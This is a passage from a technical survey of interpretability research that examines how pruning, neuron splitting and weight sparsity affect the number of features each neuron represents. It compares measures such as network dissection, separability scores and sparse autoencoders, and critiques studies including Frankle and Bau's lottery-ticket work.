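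A second meaning can still affect the count indirectly. Suppose that a neuron's marked regions have an area of 200, and that cars and cats each cover an area of 2,000. If all the marked regions lie on cars, the overlap with cars is 200/2,000 = 0.1. If half lie on cars and half on cats, the overlap with each is 100/2,100, or about 0.048. The neuron in the second case is a detector of one concept if the threshold is 0.04, but is not a detector if the threshold is 0.05. A fall in the number of detectors after compression may therefore mean that neurons have become more polysemantic, that they respond less precisely, or that they now respond to something without a label.

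Studies often report the number of different concepts alongside the number of detectors. Ten channels that all detect dogs count as ten detectors but one concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) found 407 detectors for 269 different concepts in a ResNet-18 image classifier, although these detectors were learned directions, not neurons.

Bau and colleagues call the number of different concepts the number of "unique detectors". Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, describe a unique detector as a unit that aligns with only one concept, which would make the number a rough count of monosemantic neurons. But they take the measure from network dissection, so their figures probably count different concepts too. If so, a rise in unique detectors shows that the network's neurons together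 cover more concepts, but not whether each neuron has fewer of them.

Unlike dimensionality, network dissection depends on how features line up with neurons. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly, but the number of different concepts the method found fell by 80 percent. Human raters found 71 percent of the method's labels for interpretable channels in that layer descriptive, compared with 91 percent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, these figures were 37 and 82 percent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a neuron that the method labels "crosswalk" but people describe as "horizontal lines".

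The results also depend on the labeled images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that different sets of labeled images produce very different explanations of the same model. A comparison of the original and compressed networks should therefore use the same images and the same threshold. Some concepts are still unlikely to match any channel. Each channel's marked regions cover about 0.5 percent of all positions, so a color that fills more than about a tenth of the pixels can't reach an overlap of 0.05.

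### Text with labeled concepts

Labeled text makes similar comparisons possible in language models. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) use categories such as parts of speech and news topics. They find the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each category, then calculate the fraction of all these neurons that the categories share. More overlap suggests that more neurons respond to several categories. However, structured pruning could raise the overlap by chance alone, because it shrinks the layer while the number of neurons selected stays at 80. Two random sets of 80 neurons share an average of 3.2 neurons in a layer of 2,000, and 6.4 in a layer of 1,000.

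Fereidouni and colleagues also propose a separability score, which compares a neuron's full range of activations for each of k categories:

S = √[(H(average distribution) − average H of the k distributions) / log₂ k]

H is again entropy. The score is 0 if the neuron's activations have the same distribution for every category, and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The study treats a high score as a sign of monosemanticity, but a high score does not mean that the neuron has only one feature. A neuron that is weakly active for sports articles, moderately active for business articles and strongly active for science articles could score 1, although all three topics affect it. A neuron scores 0 if it ignores the topics or responds equally to all of them. The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the model's hidden state, which need not have an activation function. Some work on pruning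 language models identifies entangled neurons using the Wasserstein distance, which also compares distributions.

### Clusters of a neuron's strongest inputs

Researchers can also count a neuron's meanings without a list of concepts. They collect the images or passages of text that activate the neuron most, use a separate network to turn each into a list of numbers, group similar lists into clusters, and count the clusters. Geva and colleagues got their figure of 3.6 patterns per neuron by having people do the grouping by eye. Researchers have to use the same separate network before and after compression, because a different one could group the same examples differently, which could look like a change in the neuron.

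Unlike network dissection, clustering can find a second meaning in a neuron, including one that nobody has labeled. But the number of clusters depends on how finely the algorithm divides the inputs, so dogs' ears against grass and against sofas may form one cluster or two.

Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can make compression seem to add features that the neuron already had. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 for cats and 7 for cars, so its top 200 inputs all show cats. If compression lowers its response to cats to 7, cars appear among the top inputs and the number of clusters rises from one to two, even though the neuron responded to cars all along. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar coordinate in a small language model, which represents different information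 at different levels of activation. Sampling inputs from several levels reduces the problem, but it also brings in weak activations that may be noise.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features in a network's activations without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the activations x of one layer go through two steps:

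c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x′ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is a direction of length 1, called an SAE feature. The numbers in c show how strongly each SAE feature is present, and x′ is the attempt to reconstruct x. There are usually more SAE features than coordinates in x. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x′‖² + α Σᵢ cᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes using many SAE features at once, and α sets the balance between the two. Newer SAEs often use separate matrices for encoding and decoding, or replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the k largest numbers in c (TopK).

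SAEs can't show how many features a layer has, because the researcher decides in advance how many directions the SAE can learn. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) notes that one feature in a small SAE may split into several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Dividing the number of SAE features by the number of neurons would therefore mostly measure the SAE size the researcher chose.

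An SAE trained on neuron activations could help estimate features per neuron. Each feature in such an SAE is a vector with one entry per neuron, so one could count the features that have a large entry for a given neuron. The count would depend on the SAE's size and the threshold for "large", so both would have to be the same before and after compression. Many SAEs can't be used this way because they are trained on the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons.

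To compare an original model with a compressed one, researchers can use SAEs in two ways:

- **Train a new SAE on each model and match their directions.** Paulo and Belrose developed a procedure for comparing two SAEs of the same model that can serve here too. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, in the way that makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both the encoder (the first step) and the decoder (the second), with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.
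- **Apply one frozen SAE to both models.** The SAE is trained on the original model and then stays unchanged. Researchers feed both models the same inputs and check whether each SAE feature still activates on the same ones, and how much worse the reconstruction has become. This avoids differences between two training runs, but it can't reveal a feature that exists only in the compressed model. If a feature's direction has turned, it may also look weaker than it is.

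Both comparisons assume that each coordinate means the same thing in the two models. This is reasonable for unstructured pruning and quantization, which leave the coordinates in place. The coordinates of a separately trained student generally do not correspond to its teacher's, even if there are equally many, so features must be matched by the inputs that activate them rather than by their directions.

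### Why SAEs disagree even without compression

Two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data and changed only the random seed, which determines their starting weights. In the language model Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two larger SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they were not simply noise.

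The training loss has many local optima, and different starting weights lead to different ones. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between runs when the SAEs were larger and more when they were trained for longer. Older ReLU designs also showed more agreement than TopK designs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 percent. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the criterion was looser, since a feature only had to resemble some decoder direction in the other SAE. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones were active on 0.18 percent of tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and mostly responded to superficial patterns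 such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but each SAE's unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs often divide the same region in different ways. In a plane, for example, many pairs of directions work equally well as axes, and the random seed may determine which pair an SAE learns.

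SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to the reference at both amounts.

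A study that trains a new SAE on the compressed model therefore needs a control, such as a second SAE trained on the original model. Suppose 40 percent of the original model's SAE features have a match in the compressed model. If two SAEs trained on the *original* model share only 42 percent of their features, compression may have changed very little. Using the same seed for both models doesn't fully solve this problem, because shared starting weights could push the SAEs toward the same features and make the models look more alike than they are. Better options are to train several SAEs on each model, or to track only features that reappear reliably across SAEs trained on the original.

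### Feature survival is not features per neuron

Feature survival is the share of the original model's SAE features that a researcher can still find in the compressed model. It can change independently of polysemanticity, so high survival doesn't show that neurons are no more polysemantic than before.

Two neurons might have one feature each, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If compression rotated these to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each would have a cosine of about 0.707 with its original direction. Both features would just pass the threshold of 0.7, so survival would be 100 percent, but the number of features per neuron would have doubled from one to two.

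Low survival is just as ambiguous, since the number of features per neuron also depends on how many neurons compression removes. Calculating features per neuron from survival would also require knowing how many new features have appeared, how many neurons each feature affects, and how many neurons are left.

### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | Question it answers | Does it count features per neuron? |
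|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities above a threshold | How many known features affect a neuron by at least a chosen amount? | Yes, for that threshold |
| Sum of sensitivities divided by the largest | How large is a neuron's total sensitivity compared with its strongest? | Approximately |
| Entropy of sensitivities | How evenly is a neuron's sensitivity spread over features? | Approximately, after conversion |
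| Feature dimensionality | How much of a dimension does a feature have to itself? | No |
| Network dissection: detectors | How many neurons match at least one labeled concept? | No |
| Network dissection: unique detectors | How many different concepts are the best match of some neuron? | No |
| Overlap of the most active neurons | How many highly active neurons do labeled categories share? | No |
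| Separability score | How well does a neuron's activation distinguish labeled categories? | No |
| Clusters of the strongest inputs | How many kinds of input activate a neuron most? | Approximately, but it misses weaker features |
| New SAE on each model | How many learned directions have a close match in the other model? | No |
| One frozen SAE on both models | Do the original model's SAE features still activate on the same inputs? | No |

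## Changing the number of neurons

The packing argument's clearest prediction is about structured pruning, which leaves fewer neurons to represent the remaining features. Plettscher tested this directly by pruning networks with known features and measuring features per neuron again after retraining. Other researchers have instead added neurons while holding the number of weights constant, which helps show whether the number of neurons or the number of weights matters more.

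### Pruning neurons in networks with known features

Plettscher's synthetic data comes from a small network with random weights. Each hidden neuron of this network is a feature, and the network's output is the correct answer. The network under test receives only a compressed version of the feature values and has to predict this answer. The simplest experiment has 32 features, ten inputs and two outputs, with about ten features present at a time.

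The network under test goes through four steps:

1. Train it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), with at least as many neurons in each hidden layer as there are features.
2. Rank the hidden neurons of all layers together by the average absolute size of their input weights, and delete the lowest-ranked ones.
3. Train the smaller network for another 50 epochs.
4. Divide the sum of each neuron's sensitivities to the features by the largest one, and average this score over the neurons.

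Plettscher did this at a range of pruning ratios, in two experiments with linear networks and four with ReLU networks. A second version of each experiment used dropout at a rate of 50 percent. At the highest pruning ratios, around 70 percent where the thesis gives a figure, the average score had changed as follows:

| Experiment | Features | Hidden neurons at the start | Without dropout | With dropout |
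|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 32 | 160 | No significant change | Slight fall |
| Linear 2 | 64 | 384 | Rise of over 5% | Slight fall |
| ReLU 1 | 16 | 96 | No significant change | No significant change |
| ReLU 2 | 32 | 160 | Fall of about 5% | Fall of about 11% |
| ReLU 3 | 64 | 384 | Fall | No trend |
| ReLU 4 | 128 | 768 | Fall | Fall |

The one rise is hard to trust. In the same experiment, the score dropped by about 7 percent between pruning ratios of 16 and 18 percent. That drop is larger than the overall rise, and it is presumably noise because the ratio changed so little. The falls are more consistent, but some of them may come from the extra training. In the third ReLU experiment, the initial training alone raised the score by about 6 percent without dropout and lowered it by about 19 percent with dropout. Retraining a network without pruning it would show how much of the later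 change is due to pruning.

Plettscher expected pruning to increase polysemanticity and offers two explanations for the cases where it decreased. Pruning may remove the neurons whose features matter least, so that the remaining neurons don't have to represent those features. It may also reduce overfitting, which would let the retrained network represent mainly the most relevant features. Under both explanations the network loses features, contrary to the packing argument's premise that they all survive.

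### A mild test of packing

The pruning ratios are based on parameters, so a ratio of 70 percent could remove quite different numbers of neurons. If pruning thinned both hidden layers of the first linear network evenly, removing 70 percent of its 5,602 parameters would remove about half of its neurons. But neurons with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, so a ranking across all layers tends to select them for removal first. The second hidden layer has 32 neurons with 128 inputs each. Deleting 30 of them would remove 70 percent of the network's parameters but only 19 percent of its neurons.

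If every feature had survived and still affected as many neurons as before, the average would have roughly doubled in the first case and risen by 23 percent in the second. Neither happened, so the simple form of the packing argument fails here, even allowing for a lot of noise.

However, these networks had little reason to pack features tightly. Each had to produce only two numbers. A linear network can do that with two neurons per hidden layer, however many features the data contain, so even severe pruning puts no real pressure on the neurons that remain. The linear networks also could not have had monosemantic neurons to begin with. A weighted sum of ten mixed inputs can generally cancel out nine features at most, which leaves every neuron sensitive to at least 23 of the 32. (Without an activation function, these units are not neurons in the strict sense anyway.)

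The ReLU experiments are closer to real networks, and without dropout the score fell in three of the four. This is weak evidence that retrained networks become slightly less polysemantic when they lose neurons they don't need. The evidence comes from a single bachelor's thesis on networks with fewer than 800 hidden neurons, and the thesis mentions no repeated runs or error bars. We can infer little from it about networks that need all their neurons.

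### Splitting neurons without adding weights

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tried the reverse of pruning by increasing the number of neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. If features interfere because they share neurons, adding neurons should reduce the interference.

Their main test is a logic task. In one version, the input is a list of 32 true-or-false variables, divided into eight groups of four, called clauses. The network has to decide whether all four variables are true in at least one clause. Each clause counts as a feature, so the researchers know exactly what the features are. The procedure starts from an ordinary network, here with eight neurons that each read all 32 variables:

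1. Train the network until it has nearly stopped improving.
2. Replace each neuron with two copies and divide its 32 input weights between them, so that each weight goes to only one copy.
3. Give both copies the original neuron's output weight. Since this adds some weights, delete the smallest weights in the network to restore the original total.
4. Continue training with the deleted weights fixed at zero, and train the unsplit network for just as long.

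The researchers split the weights either by clause, which kept each clause's four variables together, or at random. In this example, the unsplit network was 78.7 percent accurate. Splitting by clause raised accuracy to 99.4 percent, and splitting at random raised it to 88.7 percent.

According to Kong and colleagues, random splitting helps because two clauses rarely end up complete in the same neuron. If each neuron is split into α copies and each clause has k variables, the chance that a given copy receives all 2k variables of two particular clauses is about 1/α²ᵏ. There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of α²ᵏ⁻¹. With two copies per neuron and four variables per clause, that factor is 128.

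But a random split also breaks clauses apart. With eight original neurons, the chance that at least one copy keeps all four variables of a given clause is only about 57 percent, which may be why random splitting helped less. By the researchers' approximate formula, a 95 percent chance that every clause stays whole in at least one copy requires about 41 original neurons.

### Did the neurons become less polysemantic?

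One of Kong and colleagues' measures of interference was total capacity, which adds up the fraction of a dimension that each clause has to itself. With eight clauses and eight original neurons, total capacity rose from 3.9 out of a possible 8 to 7.0 after splitting neurons by clause, and to 6.8 after splitting them at random. The unsplit network had enough neurons for each clause to have its own dimension, but the clauses still shared dimensions. With 32 clauses, the unsplit network's total capacity was 7.7, close to the maximum of 8 that its neurons allow. Splitting by clause raised it to 16.9.

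They also report that the neurons' weights became less alike. With eight clauses, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.29 to 0.15 after splitting by clause and to 0.17 after splitting at random. This result is less informative because it follows largely from the splitting procedure. When each neuron receives a random half of the inputs, copies of two different neurons share about a quarter of the inputs, which roughly halves their average similarity before any further training.

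Neither measure counts features per neuron, but the task is simple enough to calculate how splitting changes that number. Each neuron reads variables from all eight clauses before the split and from four after a split by clause. After a random split, it reads from an average of 7.6 clauses, but it reads all four variables from an average of only 0.4 clauses. Random splitting therefore reduces polysemanticity greatly if only complete clauses count as features, but hardly at all if partial clauses also count.

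To get closer to how the network actually uses its neurons, the researchers traced which connections contributed when it recognized each clause. Networks split by clause generally had a smaller share of connections that served two or more clauses. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the difference was not large in every configuration.

### Image classifiers with more neurons

For images, Kong and colleagues could measure accuracy but did not know the features. They trained a small classifier on the outputs of CLIP, a pretrained image model, to sort CIFAR-100 pictures into 100 categories. They also trained a control with as many neurons and nonzero weights as the split network, but in which each copy's inputs were chosen independently, so several copies could receive the same input and some inputs could be left out.

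| Original neurons | Unsplit network | Random split | Control with overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

The gain is large for very narrow networks and nearly vanishes for wide ones, as expected if the problem was a shortage of neurons. At 32 original neurons, the control did worse than the unsplit network, so extra neurons don't always help by themselves. At four, where splitting helped most, the control did as well as the split network, so keeping the copies' inputs separate made no measurable difference there.

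Random splitting also helped more when there were more categories. With 25 original neurons, it added 0.15 percentage points of accuracy for 40 categories and 0.93 points for 100. More categories probably require more features, so this fits the idea that splitting relieves crowding. The gains also appeared when the researchers trained an image network together with its classifier instead of using CLIP. With eight classifier neurons, accuracy rose from 14 to 48 percent.

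Higher accuracy doesn't prove that neurons represent fewer features, because adding ReLU neurons also lets a network compute more complicated functions. Splitting neurons by estimated groups of features worked no better than splitting them at random when the inputs were CLIP's outputs. Kong and colleagues think their estimates missed the real features. The estimated groups did help some very narrow classifiers that were trained together with their image network. When the classifier in that experiment was given twice as many inputs, eight neurons reached 42 percent accuracy after a split by estimated groups and 15 percent after a random split. The experiments support a link between width and interference in small networks, most convincingly on the logic task, and the researchers leave transformers to future work.

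### Training language models with few weights

OpenAI has combined extra width with sparse weights in language models. A forum post about *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes training less tangled networks with many more neurons, rather than trying to untangle ordinary networks after training. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the aim is to make a model's steps easier to trace.

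In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers while forcing most of their weights to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when they replaced all other activations with average values. These averages carry no information about the particular input.

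Averaged over the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. According to the conference abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few easily interpretable connections between them. Sparser weights also made activations in the residual stream sparser.

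For a model of a given size, sparser weights make circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off between interpretability and capability, which is the clearest sign in this work that size helps. But according to the same abstract, it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and large commercial models have far more than that.

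A small circuit shows that one task needs few parts of the model, not that each neuron has few features. If small circuits mean that each feature affects fewer neurons, the packing rule implies fewer features per neuron. But circuits for a limited set of simple tasks can't rule out that the same neurons also serve features those tasks never use.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), offers somewhat broader evidence by looking at one weight at a time. It compares weight-sparse transformers with dense models, including Pythia-70m, and finds individual explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a single weight between two polysemantic neurons stands for many possible connections. If a weight has one clear explanation, the neurons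 it connects probably have few meanings, at least for that connection.

These models were trained with sparse weights, so their features could develop under that constraint. When a developer deletes weights from a trained dense model, its features have already formed without the constraint.

### When sparse weights leave features mixed

Sparse weights do not always separate features. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) trained a linear network with 188 hidden units on data with six independent factors. Each input was a mixture of all six factors, produced by a random rotation, and the network had to output six other mixtures. With ordinary training, the hidden units each responded to several factors, even though there were 31 units for every factor. Adding a penalty that favors sparse weights did not separate the factors.

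Three constraints together stopped the mixing: activations could not be negative, their squares had to be small on average, and the squares of the weights also had to be small on average. When Whittington and colleagues dropped any one of these, the mixing returned.

A calculation shows why the combination works. Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A unit that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can go as low as −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to stay above zero. A unit that computes e₁ alone has the same variance but needs a bias of only 1. The average squared activation is the variance plus the square of the bias, about 2.29 for the mixed unit and 1.33 for the other. Mixing independent factors therefore raises the average squared activation. The researchers prove a version of this for units that respond linearly to the factors. In a later correction,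 they show that nonlinear units can sometimes mix factors and have an even lower average squared activation.

Sparse weights probably failed because the inputs were already mixed. For example, rotating two factors, e₁ and e₂, by 45 degrees gives the inputs x₁ = 0.71(e₁ + e₂) and x₂ = 0.71(e₁ − e₂). A unit connected only to x₁ responds to both factors. To respond to e₁ alone, a unit has to add x₁ and x₂ in equal parts, which takes two connections. In this case, a penalty on the number or size of the weights favors the polysemantic unit.

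In the logic task of Kong and colleagues, by contrast, every input belongs to exactly one clause, so a neuron with few inputs can have only a few features. The sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues may fall in between, since their early layers can learn to separate features so that later layers need only a few connections. That would explain why sparse weights helped in two of the three settings, but nobody has tested it, for example by rotating the inputs of the logic task.

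The simulation by Whittington and colleagues also differs from real data in that all six factors are present in every example. Most features are absent from any given piece of text, which changes the representations that training favors. When the researchers instead used six categories, with only one present at a time, a penalty that encourages sparse *activations* separated them, although the same kind of penalty had failed with the six factors.

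### Removing neurons to keep one skill

If each neuron served a single skill, a developer could remove a skill by deleting its neurons. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested how close networks come to this.

They first trained small ReLU networks on a puzzle with 18 bits and six switches. Each switch has its own three bits, and the network must classify the number of ones among the active switches' bits as odd or even. One family of skills used the first three switches, either each alone or all three together. A second family used the other three switches, so the two families shared no switches or bits.

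The researchers wanted to keep the combined skill of the first family and eliminate that of the second. They measured how much the loss on the first skill changed when they removed each neuron, then deleted the neurons with the smallest effect. Performance soon fell, but 1,000 more training steps could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. Those steps are too few to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived.

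When Michaud and colleagues pruned networks as far as they could without losing the first skill, a little training could often restore part of the second. In other networks, with different widths or random starting weights, the second skill was permanently lost. Some neurons mattered for skills from both families. Since the families depend on different bits, these neurons probably mix features rather than compute a single feature that both families need.

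Further training can reduce this sharing. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks on the first combined skill with a penalty on the weights of whole neurons:

R = Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

Here g runs over the neurons, and θᵢ are the weights and bias of one neuron. Two neurons whose weight vectors each have length 1 add 2 to the penalty. One neuron with the same total sum of squares adds only about 1.41, so the penalty favors using fewer neurons. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could prune more neurons and could no longer recover the second skill at any level of pruning.

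Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialize it in Python code. Pruning neurons by their estimated importance for Python worked better at first than pruning at random, but the difference disappeared with further training. In one version, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream dimensions. The model pruned by importance took 5,365 training steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3, and a model pruned at random had a loss of 1.301 after the same number of steps. They conclude that Llama-3.2-1B has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their method can find.

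This result fits poorly with Plettscher's suggestion that pruning mainly removes neurons with unimportant features. If careful and random deletion end up working equally well, importance must be spread across many neurons, or retraining must be able to rebuild what was lost. We also can't tell from it whether the remaining neurons gained features, because the researchers did not count features before and after pruning. They tested the pruned model only on Python, so the loss of other abilities could have made room for the restored ones.

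A narrow task can require only a small fraction of a network's neurons. Michaud and colleagues could consistently prune a network from 2,400 hidden neurons to fewer than 25 while keeping 97 percent accuracy on handwritten even digits. The pruned network may have lost nearly all its ability to recognize odd digits, so this result doesn't show how many features the neurons of a pruned general-purpose model would represent.

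### Weights per neuron

The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of polysemanticity. What seems to matter more is how many inputs each neuron has and whether those inputs already mix features. Consider a layer with 8 neurons and 32 inputs, in which each input carries one feature:

| Version of the layer | Neurons | Input weights | Input weights per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 256 | 32 |
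| Half of the neurons deleted | 4 | 128 | 32 |
| Half of the weights deleted evenly | 8 | 128 | 16 |
| Each neuron split in two | 16 | 256 | 16 |

In this layer, a neuron can't have more features than it has inputs. Deleting neurons leaves that limit at 32, while deleting weights or splitting neurons lowers it to 16. Two compressed layers with the same number of weights can therefore differ in how polysemantic their neurons can be. Deleting neurons reduces the number of inputs to the next layer, which is another reason structured pruning doesn't necessarily raise the number of features per neuron across a whole network.

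The limit no longer holds when the inputs are mixtures of features, because a neuron with a single connection can then respond to every feature its input carries. Most layers of a trained dense model get at least some of their inputs from polysemantic neurons. Deleting individual weights from such a model may therefore separate its features less than results from the sparse transformers suggest, unless retraining can also rearrange the earlier layers.

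## Removing weights from image classifiers

Frankle and Bau ran the first well-known test of how removing individual weights affects the interpretability of a full-size image classifier. They started from three hypotheses. Pruning might not affect interpretability until accuracy falls. It might improve interpretability by removing connections that obscure a simpler function. Or it might reduce interpretability, because a network with fewer weights has to compress its representations, which makes human concepts harder to recognize in them. This last hypothesis resembles the packing argument, but with weights in short supply instead of neurons.

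### Concept detectors in ResNet-50

The network was ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Frankle and Bau pruned it in rounds:

1. Train the network.
2. Remove 20 percent of the remaining weights, choosing the smallest in absolute size.
3. Rewind the other weights, which means resetting them to the values they had early in the first training run.
4. Train the network again and return to step 2.

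They write that they removed the weights with the "highest" magnitudes, but this must be a slip, because the method they cite removes the smallest. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) also defines the method as removing weights below a threshold. The method comes from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could have reached similar accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights.

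Frankle and Bau then used network dissection to count the concept detectors, the units that match a labeled concept, among the 2,048 units in the last group of layers. In three networks with different starting weights, the number of detectors and the number of different concepts they matched held steady until 16.8 percent of the weights remained, after eight rounds of pruning, and then gradually fell. Accuracy also matched the original up to that point, and was a percentage point lower when 10 percent of the weights remained. Elsewhere they put the turning point at more than 90 percent of weights removed, slightly later than these figures imply. In the one network they examined more closely, detectors for objects and scenes were less stable than detectors for simpler concepts.

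In these results, pruning neither harmed nor improved interpretability, which supports the first hypothesis. Individual units were less stable than the totals. With 89 percent of the weights removed, nearly 80 percent of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70 percent of those detected the same concept as before. So only a little over half of the original detectors (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) kept their concept.

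A steady number of detectors is weak evidence that the number of features per neuron barely changed. The count uses only each unit's best match, so a unit that detects dogs could gain or lose a weaker response to cars without affecting the total.

The pruning method also limits the conclusion. Because all 2,048 units remained, the network never had to fit its features into fewer neurons. Frankle and Bau acknowledge that removing whole filters might have a completely different effect.

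Rewinding also limits what the experiment shows, because the pruned network does most of its learning after pruning. The experiment shows that a sparse network can learn about as many detectors as a dense one, but not that detectors in a trained network survive losing most of their weights. Developers often keep the trained weights and fine-tune them briefly, which gives the network much less opportunity to form new representations. The experiment also doesn't show how many units changed their concept because of pruning, since some might have changed anyway during retraining. Measuring this would require rewinding and retraining an unpruned network as well.

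### Detectors that appear without training

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) examined a pruned network before it was retrained. They pruned ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset, removing 40 percent of the weights in each round and resetting the rest to their original random values. They labeled each neuron by comparing its activations across many images with how well each concept word fit those images, according to a pretrained image-text model. They counted a neuron as interpretable if its best match was close enough.

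The share of interpretable neurons in the last group of layers rose over successive rounds, although the remaining weights were random each time. Some neurons had no recognizable concept after the first round but had one after the fourth. The only difference was that more of their weights, or of the weights in earlier layers, were zero. Most of the new concepts were simple, such as colors, and the number of neurons that detected textures fell.

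Khan and colleagues suggest that the choice of weights to remove carries information from training. Earlier research had found that magnitude pruning tends to remove weights that training was already moving toward zero, so pruning makes some of the same changes as training. But the explanation may be simpler. Having only a few inputs, even randomly chosen ones, may be enough to make a neuron respond to something simple, such as a color. Removing the same number of weights at random would help distinguish the two explanations.

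### Counting features in a toy lottery ticket

In a small network with known features, it is possible to see what such a mask (the pattern of kept and removed weights) does. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used the same kind of logic task as Kong and colleagues, with four variables in each clause. But they mixed the variables with a matrix before the hidden layer, so a neuron's weights looked meaningless. Multiplying the weights by the same matrix shows how strongly the neuron responds to each original variable:

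C₁ = W₁C₀

Here W₁ holds the hidden layer's weights, C₀ is the mixing matrix and C₁ holds the effective weights. A neuron has a code for a clause if its four effective weights for that clause have a useful pattern of signs. For example, all four must be positive in a neuron that raises the network's output.

Each effective weight is a sum over many actual weights, so removing some actual weights can create a code as well as destroy one. In one example, keeping only the largest quarter of a dense network's trained weights reduced its accuracy from 97.8 percent to 72.5 percent. When the researchers applied the same mask to the network's initial weights, many new codes appeared and accuracy was 85.6 percent before any retraining. Retraining raised it to 96.3 percent. These results support the suggestion that a mask can carry information from training.

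Crowding affected where codes ended up. During dense training, a neuron was more likely to lose a promising early match for a clause if it also nearly matched many other clauses. In the pruned example, one neuron was on course to have codes for four clauses, but retraining moved one of them to a different neuron, which preserved the feature and distributed the codes more evenly.

Bebchuk and Shavit also report the total number of codes in networks of two widths, averaged over five random seeds and three kinds of mixing matrix. Dividing by the number of neurons gives something rare in this literature, a count of known features per neuron with and without half of the weights:

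| Network | Nonzero input weights | Accuracy | Codes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 70.7% | 2.9 |
| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 77.1% | 3.3 |
| 32 neurons, random half of weights, trained from the start | 256 | 73.6% | 3.1 |
| 32 neurons, selected half of weights, rewound to the start and retrained | 256 | 76.7% | 3.3 |
| 32 neurons, selected half of trained weights, no retraining | 256 | 76.1% | 3.5 |
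| 32 neurons, selected half of trained weights, retrained | 256 | 79.0% | 3.7 |

Halving the number of weights did not make neurons less polysemantic. The largest change, from 3.3 to 3.7 codes per neuron, is about 1.5 times its standard error if we treat the runs as independent, so it may be noise. Since the inputs were already mixtures, a neuron could lose half its connections and still respond to about three clauses.

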